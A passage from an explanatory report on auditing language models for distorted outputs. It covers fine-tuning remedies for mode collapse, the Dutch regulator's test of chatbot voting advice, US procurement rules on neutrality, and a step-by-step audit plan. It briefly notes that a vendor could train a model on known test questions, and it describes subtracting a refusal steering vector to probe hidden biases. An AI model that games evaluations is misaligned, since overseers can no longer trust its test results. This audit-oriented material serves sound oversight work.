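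The method requires tags during pretraining. When Springer and colleagues added them only in post-training, variety stayed close to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. The model also had to generate tags for every answer, which adds to the text it produces. All the models were small and had only supervised post-training, so the results don't show whether the variety would survive preference training or reinforcement learning. The method also doesn't improve the distribution of content, so it would tend to preserve a stereotype in the tags as faithfully as a wide range of topics.

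### Fine-tuning on a population's answers

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests whether enough human answers can give a model the same variety as people. Its measure starts with the chance that two independent answers to the same question match:

C = Σ p(y)²

The collision ratio R is this chance for the model divided by the same chance for people. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people do, and a ratio below 1 means its answers vary more than people's, which is called over-dispersion.

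In the earlier example, librarians recommend three novels 60%, 25% and 15% of the time, so two librarians agree with probability 0.445. A model that always recommends the first novel has a ratio of 1 / 0.445, or 2.25. A model that recommends each novel equally often has a ratio of 0.75, so it is over-dispersed. But a model that swapped the shares of the first and third novels would have a ratio of 1 while recommending the wrong novel most often. A test therefore also needs a measure that compares the individual shares, such as total variation.

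Each training example gave a description of a person's demographic group and that person's answer, as the target, to one question from the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies or the World Values Survey. Before this training, three of the four chat models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen 3.5 2B, was already close to 1. With more than about 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey.

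Smaller datasets could do harm. Early in training, the ratio for Qwen 3.5 2B on the General Social Survey rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered. A developer who stopped training at that peak would have left a previously well-calibrated model with less than half its original variety.

The models also learned which answers people give. After training on all the data, their median total variation distance from people's answers fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. The final distances were larger, 0.19–0.28, for respondents whose answers were not used in training or model selection. Some of that difference is random error, because many of these comparisons used only a few people's answers. These respondents took the same surveys, so the result is weaker evidence about how the models would do on other subjects.

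The other target was the variety among accepted human solutions to programming problems. The starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved the ratio closer to 1 for all four models, including the two that had been over-dispersed. The paper also proves that the difference between the model's and people's values of C can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from people's answers to the model's. A divergence of 0.01, for example, limits the difference to 0.1. The bound is little help with long texts, because the divergence adds up over every token and the bound is useless once the total reaches 1.

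Springer and colleagues found that more post-training examples made stories less varied. Their result probably differs from the survey results because the training data differed. Supervised training moves a model toward the variety of its examples, which was low in the general chat data and as high as the population's in the surveys. When they limited the training stories to 5, 14 or 48 topics, ordinary fine-tuning narrowed the model's stories accordingly. A developer therefore needs examples that already have the target distribution, which may not exist for a population that nobody has surveyed.

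### How a correction can fail later

A correction may hold only for the prompts used to test it. Bouchouchi and colleagues found that fine-tuning against gender bias improved Llama's reading exercises but not its bedtime stories. Lists of banned names also transfer poorly. In the study by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, the models' most common names overlapped little between languages. A ban also made repetition worse in Llama 3.3 70B, which had rarely named its characters. Under the ban, the model named characters much more often and called 78 of them Zorvath.

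An update to the model can make a correction unnecessary or harmful. Suppose the developer fixes the nurse stories so that the model writes about women and men equally often. If an auditor keeps using the old weights of 0.53 and 8.5, the weighted share of women will be 5.9%, a distortion as large as the original one but in the opposite direction. Selecting outputs until they fill a target list avoids this error because it doesn't use the model's old rates. Corrections made by fine-tuning change only one version's parameters, so the developer has to repeat them for the next version.

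Correcting one attribute can change another. Suppose the nurse works in an emergency room in 10% of the model's stories about women and 60% of those about men. Balancing the genders would raise the overall share of emergency-room nurses from 13% to 35%. Training can have less predictable side effects. In one case, training on gender questions made models more likely to answer questions about physical appearance that they should have left open. Tests after a correction therefore have to include attributes that nobody meant to change.

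### What an outside body could apply itself

A regulator or auditor can use some of these remedies in its own work but can't change the answers a company's customers receive.

| Remedy | What an outside body could do itself | What it could only order |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Correct its own statistics | – |
| Selecting outputs | Build a balanced set of outputs | Selection inside a company's product |
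| Prompt changes, including verbalized sampling | Use them in its own requests | A change to the product's prompts |
| Fine-tuning on a target | Train a copy of a model with downloadable weights | Retraining of the version that the public uses |
| Tags in pretraining | Nothing for an existing model | A different training process for a future model |

Some developers let customers fine-tune a private copy of a closed model, as Lu and colleagues did with GPT-4o. An auditor could use such a copy to test whether a correction is feasible before anyone orders it. The survey results suggest that a few thousand human answers may be enough for this test, although the models behind those results had at most about 4 billion parameters. Tags in pretraining would be much harder to test, because the auditor would have to train a new model from scratch.

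## What regulators ask for and what they can test

A regulator needs evidence of a distortion before it can order a correction. It can test the product directly, as the Dutch data protection authority did with voting advice. It can also require the company to hand over documents and test results, as US federal agencies now do when they buy language models.

### The Dutch test of voting advice

On October 21, 2025, eight days before a national election, the Dutch authority warned voters not to ask chatbots which party to choose. It had tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat.

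*Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the periodic AI report of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes how the authority tested chatbots' voting advice. The authority built fictitious voter profiles from the statements in StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established online voting aids that compare a user's answers on political issues with the parties' positions. Each profile fitted one party. The authority asked the chatbots to name the three parties that best suited each profile, then checked whether the advice matched the profile's party.

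News reports give different sizes for the test. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, give 200 profiles for each party in parliament. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500, which would be 100 for each of the 15 parties. Both figures could be right if each voting aid supplied 100 profiles per party, but neither article includes this detail.

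The press release *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%. The PVV came first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%, according to DutchNews.nl (2025). The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats (CDA) or the farmers' party BBB first, even when the profile matched that party's views exactly.

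The reference standard here is the party that each voter profile matches, so every question has a right answer. If all 15 parties had the same number of profiles, a perfect adviser would have put the two favored parties first in 2 of every 15 cases, or 13%. The chatbots did so in 56%. On that assumption, at least 43% of their first recommendations wrongly named one of these two parties. The total error rate could be higher, because the chatbots may also have confused other parties with each other.

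Opinion polls would be a poor standard for this test, because a chatbot that ignored the profiles and recommended parties at random, in proportion to their poll numbers, would match the polls but give the right party to only about 7% of the profiles. The chatbots' 56% also exceeds the two parties' combined poll share of 36%. According to GMA Network's *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election*, they were on track for 20% and 16% of the vote.

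The test is strong evidence that these products gave distorted advice, since it used the chatbots available to voters and a standard that is hard to dispute. It doesn't measure the share of voters who would have received bad advice, because small parties apparently had as many profiles as large ones. Weighting each party's results by its share of the vote would give a better estimate. Real users' descriptions of their views may also be less complete than the profiles.

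### Why the Dutch test could not identify a cause

The authority concluded that nobody outside the companies can find out why a voter gets a particular recommendation, because the chatbots and the models behind them aren't transparent. Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, suggested to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a model picks a party that fits the user's side of the political spectrum and "seems like a safe choice".

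Several causes would produce that pattern. The pretraining text may contain much more about the largest parties. Post-training may have narrowed the answers until each side of the spectrum had one typical party. A system prompt or the web pages a chatbot looks up could also affect the advice. The chatbots recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with relatively little news coverage, surprisingly often. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that models name parties in proportion to how often they appear in the news.

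A researcher could choose among these causes by giving the same profiles to the base and chat versions of an open model. If the base version followed the profiles well enough to give usable answers and already favored the two parties, the problem probably began in pretraining. The result would apply only to that model, not to ChatGPT or Gemini.

The authority asked the companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, a remedy that didn't depend on knowing the cause. Van der Burgt compared this to chatbots declining to help with improvised weapons. In February 2026 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported that providers had already announced such measures and that they often didn't work. Refusals would need a separate test, since they could affect one party's voters more than others.

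The Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK) had no means to ban or regulate AI voting aids, according to its briefing *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026). The ministry had started talks with the large chatbot companies after the first test. The maker of keus.nl, the AI voting aid at the center of local complaints, took it offline voluntarily.

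The authority repeated its research before the municipal elections of March 2026. According to a headline on NL Times' *voting aid* page, chatbots ignored local parties. The authority also wants systems that give voting advice to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include accuracy and consistency. Those requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them until at least December 2027.

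### What US agencies ask vendors for

In the United States, the federal government can set conditions as a customer. Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, tells federal agencies what to put in contracts for language models. It carries out President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" and sets two principles:

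- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

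The rule for developers depends on intention, which an output test can't establish. A model could clearly favor one side because of its pretraining text or a side effect of preference training, without the developer having chosen that. Like the FTC's proposal on undisclosed steering, the rule also exempts judgments that users can see.

Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data (usually called a card), guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Cards often describe the training process, known risks and benchmark scores, but they may say little about distortion. For example, the public reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked left out calibration, although it would be an obvious test of whether a model acknowledges uncertainty.

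An agency may ask for more if its planned use requires it. The table lists the requests that matter most to an auditor.

| Further information an agency may request | How it would help an auditor |
|---|---|
| Steps in pretraining and post-training that affect factual accuracy | Suggests which stages to examine, but doesn't measure their effects |
| System prompts | Allows tests with and without the same instructions |
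| Types of output that moderation and safety filters restrict | Helps separate a refusal by a filter from one by the model |
| Changes made to comply with state or foreign rules | Identifies some deliberate changes to outputs |
| Results and methods of the vendor's bias tests | Allows someone else to repeat the tests |
| Scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions | Shows whether the model guesses when the answer is missing |
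| Changes made by a vendor that isn't the developer | May explain why the product differs from the developer's own results |

The last request matters because agencies often buy models through resellers or as part of other software. The Office of Management and Budget acknowledges that getting the information then depends on how willing the original developer is to cooperate.

Agencies should also avoid, where practicable, requirements that force a vendor to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. This protects trade secrets but usually prevents independent examination of a closed model's activations. The list of further information also omits the base model and checkpoints from individual training stages. An agency could therefore learn a lot about a company's post-training but still be unable to measure how much it changed the model's answers.

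The memo requires agencies to make the relevant documentation requirements material to the contract, so that they can terminate the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. It sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular test. It expires after two years unless the government extends it. It doesn't cover national security systems, and it only recommends, rather than requires, checks before using models under a free open-source license.

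### The Energy Department's contract clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued on May 8, turns the memo into a contract clause. Under the clause, a system's answers must not consistently help or hurt any party, ideology or point of view unless a user asks for a particular perspective. This new definition of neutrality is easier to test because an auditor can look for a systematic lean in outputs without knowing what the developer intended.

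Read literally, though, the wording conflicts with truth-seeking, because a model that correctly denies that vaccines cause autism disfavors a viewpoint. The clause doesn't specify which principle takes priority, so a tester would have to separate factual questions from questions of value before scoring the answers.

Contractors must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias. Where feasible, the tests must use ambiguous questions and prompt pairs like those in Anthropic's test. Contractors must check compliance again every year, or at another interval the government chooses, and provide a summary on request. If the government finds material bias, the contractor must correct it at no extra cost. A contractor that fails to do so can lose payments or the contract.

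A summary could leave out the most important result, which is whether the failures favored one party. Suppose a contractor reports that 190 of 200 prompt pairs, or 95%, received even-handed answers. If the ten failures split evenly between the parties, the model sometimes makes mistakes, but if all ten favored the same party, it probably has a lean. Ten flips of a fair coin would all land the same way only 0.2% of the time. The government should therefore ask how many failures there were and which party each one favored.

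The contractor also runs its own tests, partly on question sets that the government defines. These sets make results comparable between vendors, but a company that knows the questions can train its model to do well on them, so keeping some secret would help. The letter to contracting officers also mentions independent testing but doesn't specify who should do it.

The clause requires advance notice of material changes to a model's architecture, training data, safety policies or content moderation if they are likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety. It doesn't expressly mention changes to the number format used to store the model's weights, although the format affected abstention in Han's Korean experiment. An annual check may not detect a format change for months.

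For now, the clause doesn't apply to the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department says this is because applying the policy to research is complex.

### Tests for government narratives

Governments have also tested models from other countries. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. According to the evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models used for comparison.

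Such a test can show that one product repeats false claims more often than another, if the testers choose the claims fairly and check them against reliable evidence. It can't identify the cause, because it compares different companies' products. DeepSeek has published base versions of some of its models, so researchers could look for the cause by asking those and the finished versions the same questions. A government that tests a rival country's models also has an interest in the result. Publishing the questions and scoring rules would let others check the result, and including narratives from several governments would make the comparison fairer.

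The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the training process and the results of their evaluations, including, where applicable, their methods for detecting identifiable biases in the data. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk must also run evaluations and adversarial tests. None of these duties specifies a measure of political leaning or a comparison of the model before and after safety fine-tuning. But the European Commission can request access to a model to evaluate it, through its programming interface or by other technical means, so it could in principle obtain much more than a US purchasing agency asks for.

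### What each level of access supports

The Dutch result, that chatbots recommend two parties too often, shows how the available evidence limits the conclusions. The table considers this result at different levels of access.

| Access | What an auditor could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The product gives distorted advice on the tested profiles | Whether training, the system prompt or web search is responsible |
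| Developer documents | Which instructions, filters and training steps could be relevant | How much each one contributes |
| Internal activations | Whether the model distinguishes a small party from a large one internally but names the large one anyway | When it learned to do so |
| Base model and stage checkpoints | The stage at which the two parties began to dominate | Which examples in that stage caused it |
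| The means to retrain | Whether removing the safety examples changes the advice | Whether the result holds for other recipes |

Query results are enough to justify a warning to users or an order to stop a particular use. They can also narrow down the cause of a distortion if the company offers a programming interface that lets the auditor remove the system prompt and turn off web search. If the model's advice stays the same without them, the distortion more likely comes from the weights.

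An auditor with access to a model's activations can use a steering vector, a direction to add to or subtract from the activations while the model writes. The auditor can get the vector for refusals from a difference in average activations, like the one Gupta and colleagues calculated for misleading cues. Subtracting this vector makes the model less likely to refuse, so the auditor could use it to run a test like the one in *Silenced Biases*.

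A steering test needs a control, such as a random direction of the same size, because any large disturbance can change the answers. Even with a control, the test doesn't measure the distribution of outputs that users see, because steering can put a model in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. If a steered model favors one group, the auditor should look for ordinary prompts that bring out the same preference before reporting a distortion.

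Evidence from checkpoints would be the most useful addition for anyone studying safety fine-tuning, and a company could provide it without handing over any weights. The auditor would send prompts, and the company would run them on the base model and on the checkpoint from each training stage, then return the answers. To guard against selective reporting, the auditor could send the same prompts to the public product, with the same settings, and check that the answers match the final checkpoint's. This wouldn't prove that the earlier answers were genuine, so a regulator might also want an observer present during the run.

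### An audit in order

Suppose an agency wants to use a model to summarize proposed laws. An audit could proceed as follows:

1. Define the task, the reference standard and the result that would count as a failure before seeing any answers. For the summaries, the standard could be equally full and accurate coverage of the main arguments on each side.
2. Get the vendor's documents and record the model version, system prompt, filters, temperature and any use of web search. Ask about the number format too.
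3. Write prompts that resemble the real work, in several wordings and in every language the agency will use. Keep some of them from the vendor.
4. Test the product as its users will receive it, with enough independent prompts and repeated answers for the margin of error the agency needs. Run part of the test twice to see how much the results vary without any change to the model.
5. Count refusals and partial refusals separately, and have people check a sample of the automatic labels. Report the direction of each difference as well as its size.
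6. Look for other explanations by reversing the order of the arguments, exchanging the names of the parties and, if possible, removing the system prompt.
7. Ask for answers from the base model and stage checkpoints if the choice of remedy depends on the cause. If the vendor refuses, report the distortion and leave the cause open.
8. After a correction, repeat the original test and add tests for things that nobody meant to change, such as the accuracy of the summaries or the refusal rate on other subjects.
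9. Retest after every update the vendor announces, and at regular intervals in case it changes something without notice. Use the original prompts to measure the change, plus new ones in case the vendor has trained the model on the old set.
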